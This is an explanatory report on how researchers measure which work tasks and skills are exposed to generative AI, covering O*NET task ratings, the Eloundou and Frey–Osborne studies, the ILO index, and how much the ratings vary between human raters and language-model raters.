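# Which human skills resist automation by generative AI: the evidence from creative, analytical and ethical tasks

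## What does it mean for a task to be exposed to AI?

A task is exposed to artificial intelligence (AI) if an AI system could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half while keeping the quality the same. Economists adopted this definition in 2023 to estimate which kinds of work might be changed by generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Their estimates now inform policy. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) names the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum among the bodies that rely on task ratings to describe which workers AI may affect. Exposure describes only a possible time saving, so separate evidence is needed to show whether anybody uses AI for the task or loses a job over it.

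The AI in question comes in a few forms. A large language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. An image generator, such as DALL-E 2, makes a picture from a written description. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser and office software, to carry out multi-step work under a person's direction.

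### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

Paralegal work shows why economists rate tasks instead of whole jobs. Paralegals assist lawyers, and their entry in the US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, lists fourteen tasks. Several consist almost entirely of reading and writing, such as editing briefs and contracts, analysing statutes and decisions, or summarising case records. Others involve dealing with people, such as meeting clients, calling witnesses to testify, or arbitrating disputes. A language model may transform the first group and barely change the second, so a single rating for the whole job would average over very different kinds of work.

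Economists were analysing work as a series of tasks before generative AI. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) studied how computers had changed American work since 1960 by dividing it into tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They estimated that computers explained about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would have missed.

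Most exposure ratings start from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET) database. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. It also describes the skills, knowledge, abilities and working conditions that go with each occupation. The information comes largely from surveys of workers and occupational experts, and O*NET has had to enlarge its samples to make up for falling response rates.

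O*NET distinguishes skills from tasks, which matters for any claim about "skills that resist automation". Its entry for paralegals includes the skills of critical thinking (using logic and reasoning to find the strengths and weaknesses of alternative solutions) and judgement and decision making (weighing the costs and benefits of possible actions). Both skills belong to the occupation as a whole, so a paralegal may think critically when reviewing a contract and when questioning a client. When AI drafts an acceptable contract, it completes a task that used to require critical thinking, but the paralegal may still need that skill to check the draft.

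### Exposure, automation, augmentation and job loss

Suppose a paralegal takes four hours to summarise the records of a case. If a language model drafts the summary in minutes and the paralegal needs ninety minutes to check and correct it, the task is exposed, because the total time has fallen by more than half with no loss of quality. If the draft tends to omit important records, and the paralegal has to reread the whole file to find the gaps, the saving disappears. Carrying exhibits to a courtroom and setting up the equipment there is not exposed to a language model. Some tasks fall in between, since AI could speed them up only after somebody builds further software, such as a link to the law firm's files. Rating studies use different conventions for how much to count these tasks.

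Automation and augmentation differ in who does the task once AI is in use. A law firm automates a summary of records if its software collects the records, writes the text and files it without a paralegal. It augments the paralegal if the paralegal asks for a draft, checks it against the records and rewrites the weak parts. The exposure rating is the same in both cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), sorts every occupation into four levels of exposure, from low to very high, and warns that the levels do not separate automation from augmentation. BLS adds that exposure implies nothing about job loss, wages, productivity or the likelihood that employers will adopt AI.

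Adoption may lag far behind exposure. Mouchel and colleagues note that a technically suitable task may go on as before because access to AI is limited, connecting it to existing systems is costly, or demand is low. Some researchers therefore also measure observed exposure, which counts the tasks that people are recorded doing with AI.

Even wide adoption of AI would not determine how many paralegals firms employ. If legal research takes half as long, a firm can cut staff or take on more cases with the same staff. In *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* (2025), BLS expected AI to make paralegals more efficient at research and document preparation, and thought this might reduce demand for them. It still projected almost no change in employment, from 376,200 jobs in 2024 to 376,800 in 2034. This forecast could be wrong, but it shows that high exposure and stable employment are compatible.

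Pay can also change when the number of jobs does not. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) compared language models with satellite navigation. Once any driver could find any address, a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets lost much of its value. Uber could then recruit drivers who lacked it, and hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent in the cities it entered. Frey and Osborne expected generative AI to bring similar competition to writers and designers.

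A serious objection to adding up tasks in this way is that it treats them as independent, as BLS acknowledges. A paralegal who has read the whole file may conduct a better meeting with the client, so handing the reading to AI could make the meeting worse. Frey and Osborne raise the opposite problem with the example of lamplighters. No engineer built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp-post, so a task-by-task assessment would have found the occupation safe. But electric lighting removed the need to climb, and control from substations later removed most of the jobs. Task ratings may therefore miss changes that come from reorganising the work.

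### What economists expected of computers

Before generative AI, the standard expectation was that computers would take over routine work and make people more valuable at everything else. This expectation relied on Autor and colleagues' definition of a routine task as one that a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, as in calculation, record-keeping or repetitive assembly. Many other tasks have no such rules because the people who do them well cannot explain how, or as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell". These tasks without explicit rules include driving through city traffic, legal writing, medical diagnosis, and persuading and managing other people.

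Their model makes the two effects explicit. Let *R* be routine labour, *N* nonroutine labour and *C* computer capital, and let output be

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The model adds computing (*C*) to routine labour (*R*), so a unit of either does the same job, and firms switch to computing as its price falls. Nonroutine labour (*N*) enters by multiplication, so one more unit of it adds β × ((*R* + *C*)/*N*)^(1−β) to output, where β is a constant between 0 and 1. This amount grows with *C*, so cheaper computing raises the value of an hour of nonroutine work. In law, for example, computerised literature searches improve the quality of legal research.

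The American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this account. Autor and colleagues measured workers' tasks against the 1960 distribution, so the average worker began at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average had risen to the 62nd percentile for nonroutine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, and had fallen to the 44th for routine cognitive work. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest, and small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. These data are observational, but the timing and the pattern across industries both support the account.

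The prediction depended on how people programmed computers at the time. Autor and colleagues wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation because computers needed explicit instructions. They mentioned neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, but said these had so far played little part.

A decade later Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2017, argued that this limit was giving way. With enough data, a program could infer patterns that nobody had written down. They expected computers to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion. In their view, three engineering bottlenecks would hold for another decade or two:

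- perception and manipulation, which includes finger and manual dexterity and work in cramped or cluttered places;
- creative intelligence, where the obstacle was stating human values clearly enough to program them, since producing novelty as such was easy;
- social intelligence, which covers negotiation, persuasion, care and the ability to read other people's reactions.

To quantify this, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They described each occupation using nine O*NET variables that represented the bottlenecks, including originality, negotiation and manual dexterity. They then trained a statistical classifier on the labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations. They found that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 0.7. Paralegals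 scored 0.94, while lawyers were rated low risk.

The estimate is weak evidence that creative and social skills are safe from automation, though it is often used to support that claim. The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but this shows only that the labels were consistent with the nine variables, not that they were right. The researchers had chosen both the labels and the variables in the belief that creativity and social skill were hard to automate, so the safety of those skills was largely an assumption of the study. Frey and Osborne also said they were estimating what might become technically possible, and did not try to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate.

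### How language models and image generators unsettled this

Language models bypass both of the obstacles that these economists had relied on. Polanyi's point was that people cannot state the rules of a good letter or a persuasive argument. Language models don't need stated rules, because they learn patterns from the letters and arguments that people have already written. The obstacle to creativity was the difficulty of encoding human values in a program. Developers now ask people to rate a model's answers, without having to explain their ratings, and adjust the model towards the answers that score well. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Image generators also made it possible for anyone who could describe a picture to produce designs and illustrations.

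In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne noted that ten years earlier they had placed journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk of automation. They now thought that AI might replace human labour in many virtual settings, including social ones, and suggested that if people can do a task remotely, AI may be able to automate it. They still expected people to keep face-to-face work, long-standing relationships, original conceptual leaps and physical work where mistakes are costly.

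Some of this revised list is also out of date. Frey and Osborne suspected that the language models of 2023 were close to the upper limit, and they described generative AI as a tool that needs a person to write the prompt and select the result. By 2026, Mouchel and colleagues were rating tasks against a much more capable system, an agent that reasons, plans, browses the web and uses ordinary office software with the worker's own access rights.

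### Three reasons a task may stay with people

People may still do a task themselves because AI does it badly, because people or institutions want a human to do it, or because nobody has tested whether AI can do it. These explanations require different evidence and have different implications for how long people will keep doing the task.

The bottlenecks to automation that Frey and Osborne identified in 2013 were tasks machines could not yet do well. They observed, for example, that robots could not reliably pick up irregular objects in a cluttered home. Such a claim can be tested directly, and a better system can overturn it, as happened with similar claims about much of writing and illustration.

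Unlike a technical gap, a preference for humans does not go away as AI improves. A law may require a person to make a decision, a client may insist on dealing with a person, or a profession may refuse to use the technology. Frey and Osborne left regulation and public acceptance out of their 2013 probabilities, but gave examples of how both can block automation. In 2011, for example, the UK government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it. In 2023 they added the example of the joint strike by Hollywood screenwriters and actors against the use of generative AI. Such barriers may outlast any technical gap, or may vanish if the law changes.

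A task can receive a low exposure score because AI fails at it or because nobody has tested it, and the second reason is easier to overlook. According to BLS, the theoretical ratings behind its categories assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and most of its sources leave out image and video generation. Records of use also have gaps. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6 per cent of the tasks they could match had a positive score for recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A zero might mean that AI is no help with the task, but it might equally mean that adoption is slow, that workers use another product, or that the task is too rare to appear in the data.

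Many real cases mix these explanations. Driverless cars spread slowly partly because of their technical limits and partly because, as Frey and Osborne noted, people accept far less risk from software in public spaces than from software that writes essays. A rater might likewise mark arbitrating a dispute, one of the paralegal's fourteen tasks, as unexposed because a language model would misjudge the dispute, because the parties would not accept its ruling, or because the rater has never seen anyone try. In 2023, GPT-4 produced the most widely used ratings without being required to show its reasoning, so readers cannot tell from the label alone which reason applies.

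## Which tasks and skills did the rating studies find most and least exposed?

Rating studies put translation, writing, survey research and clerical work near the top of the exposure scale, and manual work such as dishwashing or finishing concrete at the bottom. Researchers most often use the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) as their benchmark. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and GPT-4. *GPTs are GPTs* also reported that exposure was lower in occupations where critical thinking matters more, other skills being equal. Much of the belief that critical thinking is safe from AI comes from this result.

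### How the raters scored each task

Eloundou and colleagues used 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from version 27.2 of O*NET, along with its 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions of work that can form part of several tasks. Human raters scored every activity and a subset of the tasks, and the researchers then converted the activity scores into task scores. The researchers labelled the activities that clearly needed physical skill, and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest. An early version of GPT-4 also scored every task, using slightly different wording of the instructions. The human and GPT-4 ratings differ in places, and Eloundou and colleagues do not treat either as the truth.

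Raters imagined a worker of average expertise with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model handled only text, took in no more than 2,000 words at a time, and had no information from the past year. Raters counted quality as equal if a reviewer could not tell that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their threshold of at least a 50 per cent time saving is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters estimated.

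The raters chose between four labels:

- **E0, not exposed.** The model does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality. One example in the instructions is repairing products after an inspection, because more than half of that task needs hands.
- **E1, exposed to the model alone.** This covers writing and editing text or code, translating, summarising documents of medium length and answering questions about a document.
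- **E2, exposed with further software.** The model alone is not enough, but the rater can easily imagine software built on it that would be. One example is a legal program that summarises all the earlier cases in an area of law and drafts research memos for a firm.
- **E3, exposed with image capabilities.** The worker would also need a system that can read scanned pages or create and edit pictures. Eloundou and colleagues counted E3 tasks as E2 in all their analyses, so their results do not show exposure to image generators separately.

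The 2023 rating instructions classed summarising documents of more than 2,000 words and looking up recent facts on the internet as E2, but general-purpose chatbots now do both without special software. The 2023 scores for the model alone therefore probably understate what a worker can do with a current assistant.

Raters had to label a task E0 if it required a high degree of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration, whether or not AI could do the task well. A low score for teaching or care work is therefore weak evidence that AI is bad at it. The rule did not exclude all social tasks, however. The instructions give negotiating a contract as an example of E2, because each side could write down its position and have a model resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to agree to work this way. Prescribing medication is another E2 example, with a person making the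 final decision.

### From labels to scores

Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels into three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with each label, then

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Suppose raters label two of an occupation's ten tasks E1, four E2 and four E0. Alpha is 2/10, or 0.2. Beta is (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.4. Zeta is (2 + 4)/10, or 0.6. Alpha is meant as a lower bound on exposure and zeta as an upper bound. Beta, the main measure, gives E2 tasks half credit because somebody still has to build and pay for the software. The half weight is a convention, and results change considerably when researchers choose another.

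For most occupation scores, Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of those it calls "supplemental". If the two E1 tasks in the example were supplemental and the other eight were core, alpha would fall from 0.2 to 0.11 and beta from 0.4 to 0.33. Neither the weighted nor the unweighted scores measure how many hours workers spend on each task. Barbers came out with reasonably high exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues call curious and attribute to the lack of weights for how important each task is to the job.

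### The most exposed work

Across all tasks, the human raters and GPT-4 gave almost the same answer for the model alone and differed more once further software counted.

| Share of all tasks exposed | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone (alpha) | 15% | 14% |
| Further software at half credit (beta) | 31% | 35% |
| Further software at full credit (zeta) | 47% | 56% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the exposed tasks therefore depended on software that raters had to imagine. For whole jobs, the version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 estimated that 1.8 per cent could have over half their tasks affected by a language model with a simple interface. With current and likely future software, the share rose to just over 46 per cent.

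When human raters considered the model alone, the most exposed occupations were interpreters and translators (76.5 per cent of tasks), survey researchers (75 per cent), and poets, lyricists and creative writers (68.8 per cent). Public relations specialists and animal scientists followed at 66.7 per cent. When tasks that would need additional software also counted in full, the raters marked every task of mathematicians, tax preparers, financial quantitative analysts, and writers and authors as exposed. These occupations differ widely in how creative, routine or abstract they are, but they all work mostly with text, numbers or code and produce mostly the same.

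Exposure also rose with education, up to a point. O*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the preparation they require. The average beta on the human ratings was 0.06 in the lowest zone, which includes dishwashers, 0.47 in the fourth, which includes database administrators and graphic designers, and 0.43 in the fifth, which includes lawyers and pharmacists. Occupations entered through an apprenticeship averaged only 0.04. This pattern differs from earlier forecasts. After Eloundou and colleagues controlled for pay and other measures of automation, the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated in 2013 as more likely to be computerised were, if anything, slightly less exposed to language models.

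### The International Labour Organization's index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, built its index differently, which makes it a useful check. It worked with Poland's National Research Institute and started from Polish task data instead of O*NET. Harrington reports in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* that the 2025 version draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. The researchers surveyed workers about the tasks, then held several rounds of discussion with international experts. According to a summary by Aix-Marseille University, they used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for the tasks in the ILO's international classification of occupations. They then sorted occupations into four levels of exposure.

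The most exposed jobs on this index are clerical. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) lists data entry, document formatting and scheduling as typical clerical tasks that AI can already do efficiently. About a quarter of jobs worldwide have some exposure. The share is 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. Women hold more clerical jobs than men, so 4.7 per cent of women's employment is in the highest exposure category, compared with 2.4 per cent of men's. The ILO's researchers expect AI to change most of these jobs without eliminating them, since few consist entirely of tasks that AI can automate.

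The two indices rank occupations similarly. *The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) applied both to 130 occupational groups in India and found a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The indices differ on the most exposed occupations, which were writers and mathematicians for Eloundou and colleagues' raters and clerks for the ILO. This difference affects how exposure relates to pay in Mishra's data. Among salaried Indian graduates, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation on Eloundou and colleagues' measure went with about 20 per cent higher pay. On the ILO index, pay rose with exposure over most of the range and then fell at the top, where the clerical jobs are. The indices define exposure slightly differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes,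 while the ILO index scores how far AI could automate the task.

Both indices average over everyone with the same occupational title, which hides differences between their jobs. *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate 1.5 million tasks from nearly 200,000 UK civil service job advertisements. Administrative support and records management were among the most exposed tasks, as the ILO index would suggest, but so were data analysis and policy development, which senior grades mostly do. Even so, 47 per cent of the most senior roles fell in the low-exposure group, compared with 20 per cent of all roles. Senior roles were therefore less exposed within this large office-based employer, although better-paid jobs are more exposed across the whole economy, mainly because they are office jobs. The civil service ratings are a language model's predictions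 from job advertisements, and nobody tested whether AI could do the work.

### The least exposed work

Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations in which no task was exposed on any measure. Nearly all are manual, including stonemasons, roofers' helpers, motorcycle mechanics, meat cutters, short-order cooks, dishwashers, and operators of dredges and pile drivers. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, later averaged the scores by type of work and found the same pattern. Cleaning and grounds maintenance scored 2.6 out of 100, construction and extraction 8.9, and farming, fishing and forestry 9.7. The ILO index also shows this pattern. Mishra reports that farm work and elementary occupations, such as labouring on a building site, have essentially no exposure on any of the indices.

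These results follow almost directly from the question raters were asked. They had to assume a program that handles text on a laptop, with no physical tools except any equipment the task mentioned, and such a program cannot lay a floor. The list therefore shows where a language model is of little use and doesn't measure what other machines can do. For example, dishwashing is one of the 34 occupations, though machines have done part of that work for decades.

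Some occupations with no exposure to language models are among the most exposed to robots. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, listed 16 capabilities that robot developers are pursuing, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. They used a language model to score how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 human abilities, then weighted the scores by how much each occupation uses each ability. Pile-driver operators were the most exposed of 774 occupations, and operators of dredges, paving machines, surface-mining excavators and rail-track equipment were also in the top 20. All five are among the 34 occupations with no exposure to language models. Telemarketers and university teachers of literature and philosophy were among the least exposed to robots.

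Sartor and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound. It assumes that robots will gain the general abilities developers hope for, and leaves out cost, regulation and the limits of current hardware. They note that humanoid robots have yet to show that they can do useful work with their hands. Limits in robotics therefore still protect many manual jobs, and ratings of language models can't be used to predict how quickly those limits might be overcome.

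Athletes are also on the list of 34, but they are protected because spectators want to watch people compete, so a machine that ran faster than a sprinter would not replace the sprinter.

Low exposure also does not mean that a job is good or secure. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared exposure with O*NET's data on working conditions in 754 occupations. Occupations less exposed to language models generally had more hazardous, dirty or repetitive work, or gave workers less freedom. About 41 million Americans, nearly a third of the workers covered, were in occupations with worse than typical conditions and lower than typical exposure. These included construction labourers, truck drivers, nursing assistants and cleaners. Software can still change such jobs in ways that exposure ratings don't measure. In Yu's example, hotel programs that assign rooms to cleaners can alter their workload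 and their control over it.

In India, low exposure among graduates partly reflects discrimination. Mishra found that 32 per cent of employed graduates from the Scheduled Tribes, a historically excluded group, worked in farm or elementary occupations, compared with 12 per cent of upper-caste graduates. AI is unlikely to affect the current work of graduates in these jobs, but they also miss out on office jobs, where exposure is associated with higher pay.

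### Does the evidence show that critical thinking is safe?

The claim that critical thinking resists AI rests largely on a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. O*NET rates how important each skill is to each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues used its ten "basic skills", which include writing, science and critical thinking, and added programming because they already knew that the models could write code. They then estimated

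exposure of an occupation = *a* + *b*₁ × importance of skill 1 + … + *b*₁₁ × importance of skill 11 + error

Each coefficient *b* shows how an occupation's exposure varies with the importance of one skill, holding the other ten constant. A positive coefficient means that occupations where the skill is more important are more exposed. The table gives coefficients for seven of the eleven skills, based on the human ratings.

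| Skill | Model alone (alpha) | Further software at half credit (beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.637 | 0.623 |
| Writing | 0.368 | 0.467 |
| Monitoring | −0.067 | −0.149 |
| Learning strategies | −0.072 | −0.209 |
| Active learning | −0.157 | −0.065 |
| Science | −0.114 | −0.230 |
| Critical thinking | −0.264 | −0.196 |

Eloundou and colleagues concluded that occupations requiring science and critical thinking were less likely to be affected by the language models of the time. The Decoder, a news site about AI, shortened this to say that jobs relying heavily on science and critical thinking were "less at risk".

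The coefficients are weak evidence about the skill itself, because the regression compares occupations and doesn't control for physical or in-person work. For example, a ward nurse and an office clerk might do the same amount of writing. The nurse needs more critical thinking, but also works at the bedside, where raters had to assume that a laptop program would help much less than it would at the clerk's desk. With many pairs like this, the coefficient on critical thinking would be negative even if a model could reason about patients as well as the nurse does.

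How much of the result comes from this is unknown, but physical work can have a large effect. In Yu's study, the link between exposure and poor working conditions shrank by almost three-quarters after adjustment for how physically demanding each occupation was. Eloundou and colleagues made no such adjustment in their skill regression. The rule that assigns E0 to tasks with much human interaction would push the coefficient the same way, since many jobs that demand careful thinking, such as counselling, consist largely of talking to people.

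The science skill has a negative coefficient, but science jobs can still be highly exposed. Animal scientists were among the five most exposed occupations, and Tech Brew (2024), reporting on the *Science* article, told readers that scientists and technologists stood to be affected the most. Scientists write reports, analyse data and often write code, and raters considered those tasks highly exposed. The negative coefficient applies only to the importance of scientific methods after accounting for writing, programming and the other skills.

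The same problem affects critical thinking, since mathematicians and survey researchers depend on it and rank near the top of the exposure ratings. In one worked example from the raters' instructions, computer scientists apply "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology. Although the task sounds demanding, it is labelled E1, exposed to the model alone.

The outcome in the regression is also a set of guesses. In 2023, while the public version of ChatGPT still ran on models older than GPT-4, people familiar with language models estimated whether a text-only system limited to 2,000 words would halve the time a task takes. Nobody tested a model on problems that required critical thinking. Researchers have since begun to test models on work tasks in general. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers graded what language models produced for 6,648 O*NET tasks, on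 a scale whose lowest grade means the work would have to be redone from scratch.

GPT-4's ratings of the same tasks provide slight evidence in the opposite direction. Yu compared exposure with O*NET's measure of how free workers are to decide their own tasks and priorities. Within broad families of occupations, those with more freedom tended to be more exposed. Freedom to set priorities is not the same as critical thinking, and Yu's comparison is as indirect as the skill regression. But if work that involves deciding for oneself were generally safe from language models, occupations with more freedom should have been less exposed.

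## How much do the ratings depend on who rates and by what rule?

Office work scores higher than manual work for exposure in nearly every set of ratings, whoever does the rating. The total amount of exposed work varies much more from one set to another, and so does the order of tasks within office work. That order matters for claims about creative, analytical and ethical skills because many of the tasks that need these skills are office tasks.

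### Human raters and GPT-4

Eloundou and colleagues compared their human ratings with GPT-4's. The two sets matched for 80.8 per cent of tasks on whether the model alone could halve the time a task takes (alpha). The correlation between them was only 0.223, where 1 would mean identical ratings and 0 no relationship.

Both figures can be true because few tasks received the E1 label. Out of every 100 tasks, people gave it to about 15 and GPT-4 to about 14. They disagreed about the label on about 19 tasks, so only about 5 received it from both.

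| Of every 100 tasks | GPT-4: E1 | GPT-4: not E1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: E1 | 5 | 10 |
| Humans: not E1 | 9 | 76 |

The 81 matches consist mostly of the 76 tasks that neither side labelled E1. Two raters who handed out the same numbers of labels at random would still match on about 75 tasks. The correlation allows for this. If *h* and *g* are the shares of tasks that humans and GPT-4 labelled E1, and *b* is the share that both did, then

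*r* = (*b* − *hg*) / √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *g*(1 − *g*))

With *h* = 0.15, *g* = 0.14 and *b* = 0.05, *r* is about 0.23, close to the published figure. GPT-4 therefore agreed with only about a third of the E1 labels people assigned.

When E2 tasks counted in full (zeta), people and GPT-4 agreed on almost the same share of labels, 82.1 per cent, but the correlation was higher, at 0.654. Each rated about half of all tasks as exposed under this rule, so random labels would have matched only about half the time. People and GPT-4 agreed fairly well on whether AI could help given the right software, but poorly on whether a chatbot could help by itself.

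This disagreement changes which skills look exposed. On alpha, the five occupations GPT-4 rated most exposed were mathematicians, correspondence clerks, blockchain engineers, court reporters and proofreaders. None of them was in the human raters' top five, which included translators and creative writers.

Eloundou and colleagues also noted that raters tended to struggle with tasks for which a regulation or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, such as making decisions and counselling. Raters also tended to struggle with tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help. The ratings are therefore least dependable for much of the work that people expect humans to keep doing.

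### Ratings made by newer models

Researchers now often use language models to rate tasks, since the models can label thousands of them cheaply. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rules and identical task descriptions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of labels, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

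AI models' ratings differ widely for analytical and managerial jobs. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini rated them much lower, and that the models also disagreed about chief executives. GPT-4 rated economists as 10 per cent exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50 per cent and Claude as 80 per cent, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* Progress in AI cannot explain all of these differences, because the three newer models date from the same year. Depending on which model did the rating, Yin and colleagues' county-level estimates of AI's effect on employment showed either a statistically significant fall or a rise too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They consider the method circular because it uses the technology under study as the measuring tool.

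Small changes in the instructions also affect the ratings. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far people can delegate tasks to AI agents, used models to rate tasks from 0 to 3. The average was 1.33 under a neutral instruction and 1.64 when the instruction told the model it was a coding agent with tools. Each model gave similar ratings when it repeated the task under identical instructions, so a stable score may only reflect an unchanged prompt.

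One proposed remedy is to make models rate from evidence. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, first asked models for labels without supporting material. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, altered more than 20 per cent of the labels. When each model also received relevant news articles, research abstracts and facts about the occupation, the figure fell below 1.6 per cent. Human and automated judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72 per cent of disagreements. This preference only weakly supports the labels. In a later paper, the same researchers declined to use such comparisons as evidence because they had run them on hand-picked items.

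Models have a similar problem when they grade finished work. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 set-ups in which a language model graded AI answers to workplace tasks. People with experience in the relevant occupation judged 61.1 per cent of the answers acceptable, while the models' figures ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent. Most set-ups did better than chance at picking the preferred answer from a pair, but the best was right only about two-thirds of the time. A simple statistical program that looked only at which words each answer contained did almost as well.

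### Rating the tasks again in 2026

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues re-rated all 18,796 O*NET tasks to measure how much the choice of rater and rule matters. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from six developers. Their rule kept the 2023 labels but assumed the more capable AI agent of 2026. Each model had to divide a task into two to five steps and base the label on whatever took most of the worker's time, so a quick drafting step could not make a mostly physical task count as exposed.

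Each model rated every task twice. In one run it had up to five passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, and six facts about working conditions. In the other it had only descriptions of the task and the occupation. The researchers then combined the seven scores, either as a plain average or with weights that best fitted recorded use of Claude. In the fitted version, half the weight went to Alibaba's Qwen3, the model with the lowest scores, because most tasks had no recorded use and low scores fitted them best.

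With evidence and fitted weights, some occupations moved a long way from their 2023 scores.

| Occupation | 2023 score (GPT-4) | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The exposure ratings that rose are for analytical work with many documents, partly because long files and recent facts no longer require extra software. The new rule also lists comparing documented options, breaking down ambiguous problems and outlining negotiation strategies as examples of E1 tasks. Part of the rise therefore comes from the rating instructions, and nobody tested the models on this work.

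Scores fall most in physical work and work built around real-time interaction. The rule again explains much of the fall, since it assigns E0 when in-person contact dominates a task. The weights may have lowered the paediatricians' score further, because they favour models that give low scores wherever people rarely use Claude. The paediatricians' score of 0.05 is therefore poor evidence about whether AI can diagnose a sick child.

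Creating and editing digital images to a specification still gets only half credit, because the 2026 rule puts it under E3. So an illustration that an image generator could produce in a minute adds half as much to an occupation's score as a letter that a chatbot could draft.

### How much should software that nobody has built count?

GPT-4 had labelled 13.5 per cent of tasks E1, meaning AI can do them by itself, and six of the seven new models that saw evidence gave a higher share. The new models put fewer tasks in the group that needs further software or image capabilities, between 12 and 24 per cent compared with GPT-4's 41.4 per cent. Comparisons of total exposure therefore depend on how much weight these tasks receive. Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 under a range of weights.

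| Weight on E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 ratings | 2026, plain average | 2026, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Under the 2023 ratings, changing the weight without changing any label can raise the number of exposed workers more than thirteenfold. The 2026 ratings give more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings at low weights and fewer at high weights, so a researcher could use the same data to report that exposure had risen or fallen.

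The weight depends on the purpose of the index, so no data can settle it. In the E2 example, whether a legal program that drafts research memos would halve a paralegal's time is a factual question, but if nobody has built the program yet, whether the paralegal counts as exposed today depends on how the index will be used. A government deciding whom to help this year might give the task no credit, while one planning training courses for the next decade might give it full credit. Evidence on how quickly firms build such programs would improve the second government's forecast, but it could not show that the first had chosen the wrong purpose.

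Researchers can fit the weight to data on AI use. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, found that a weight of 0.24 best predicted which British workers said they used AI in 2023–24, but it predicted no better than the usual 0.5 for workers left out of the fitting. The fitted weight also reflects early adoption, which is weak evidence of how much unrealised potential should count.

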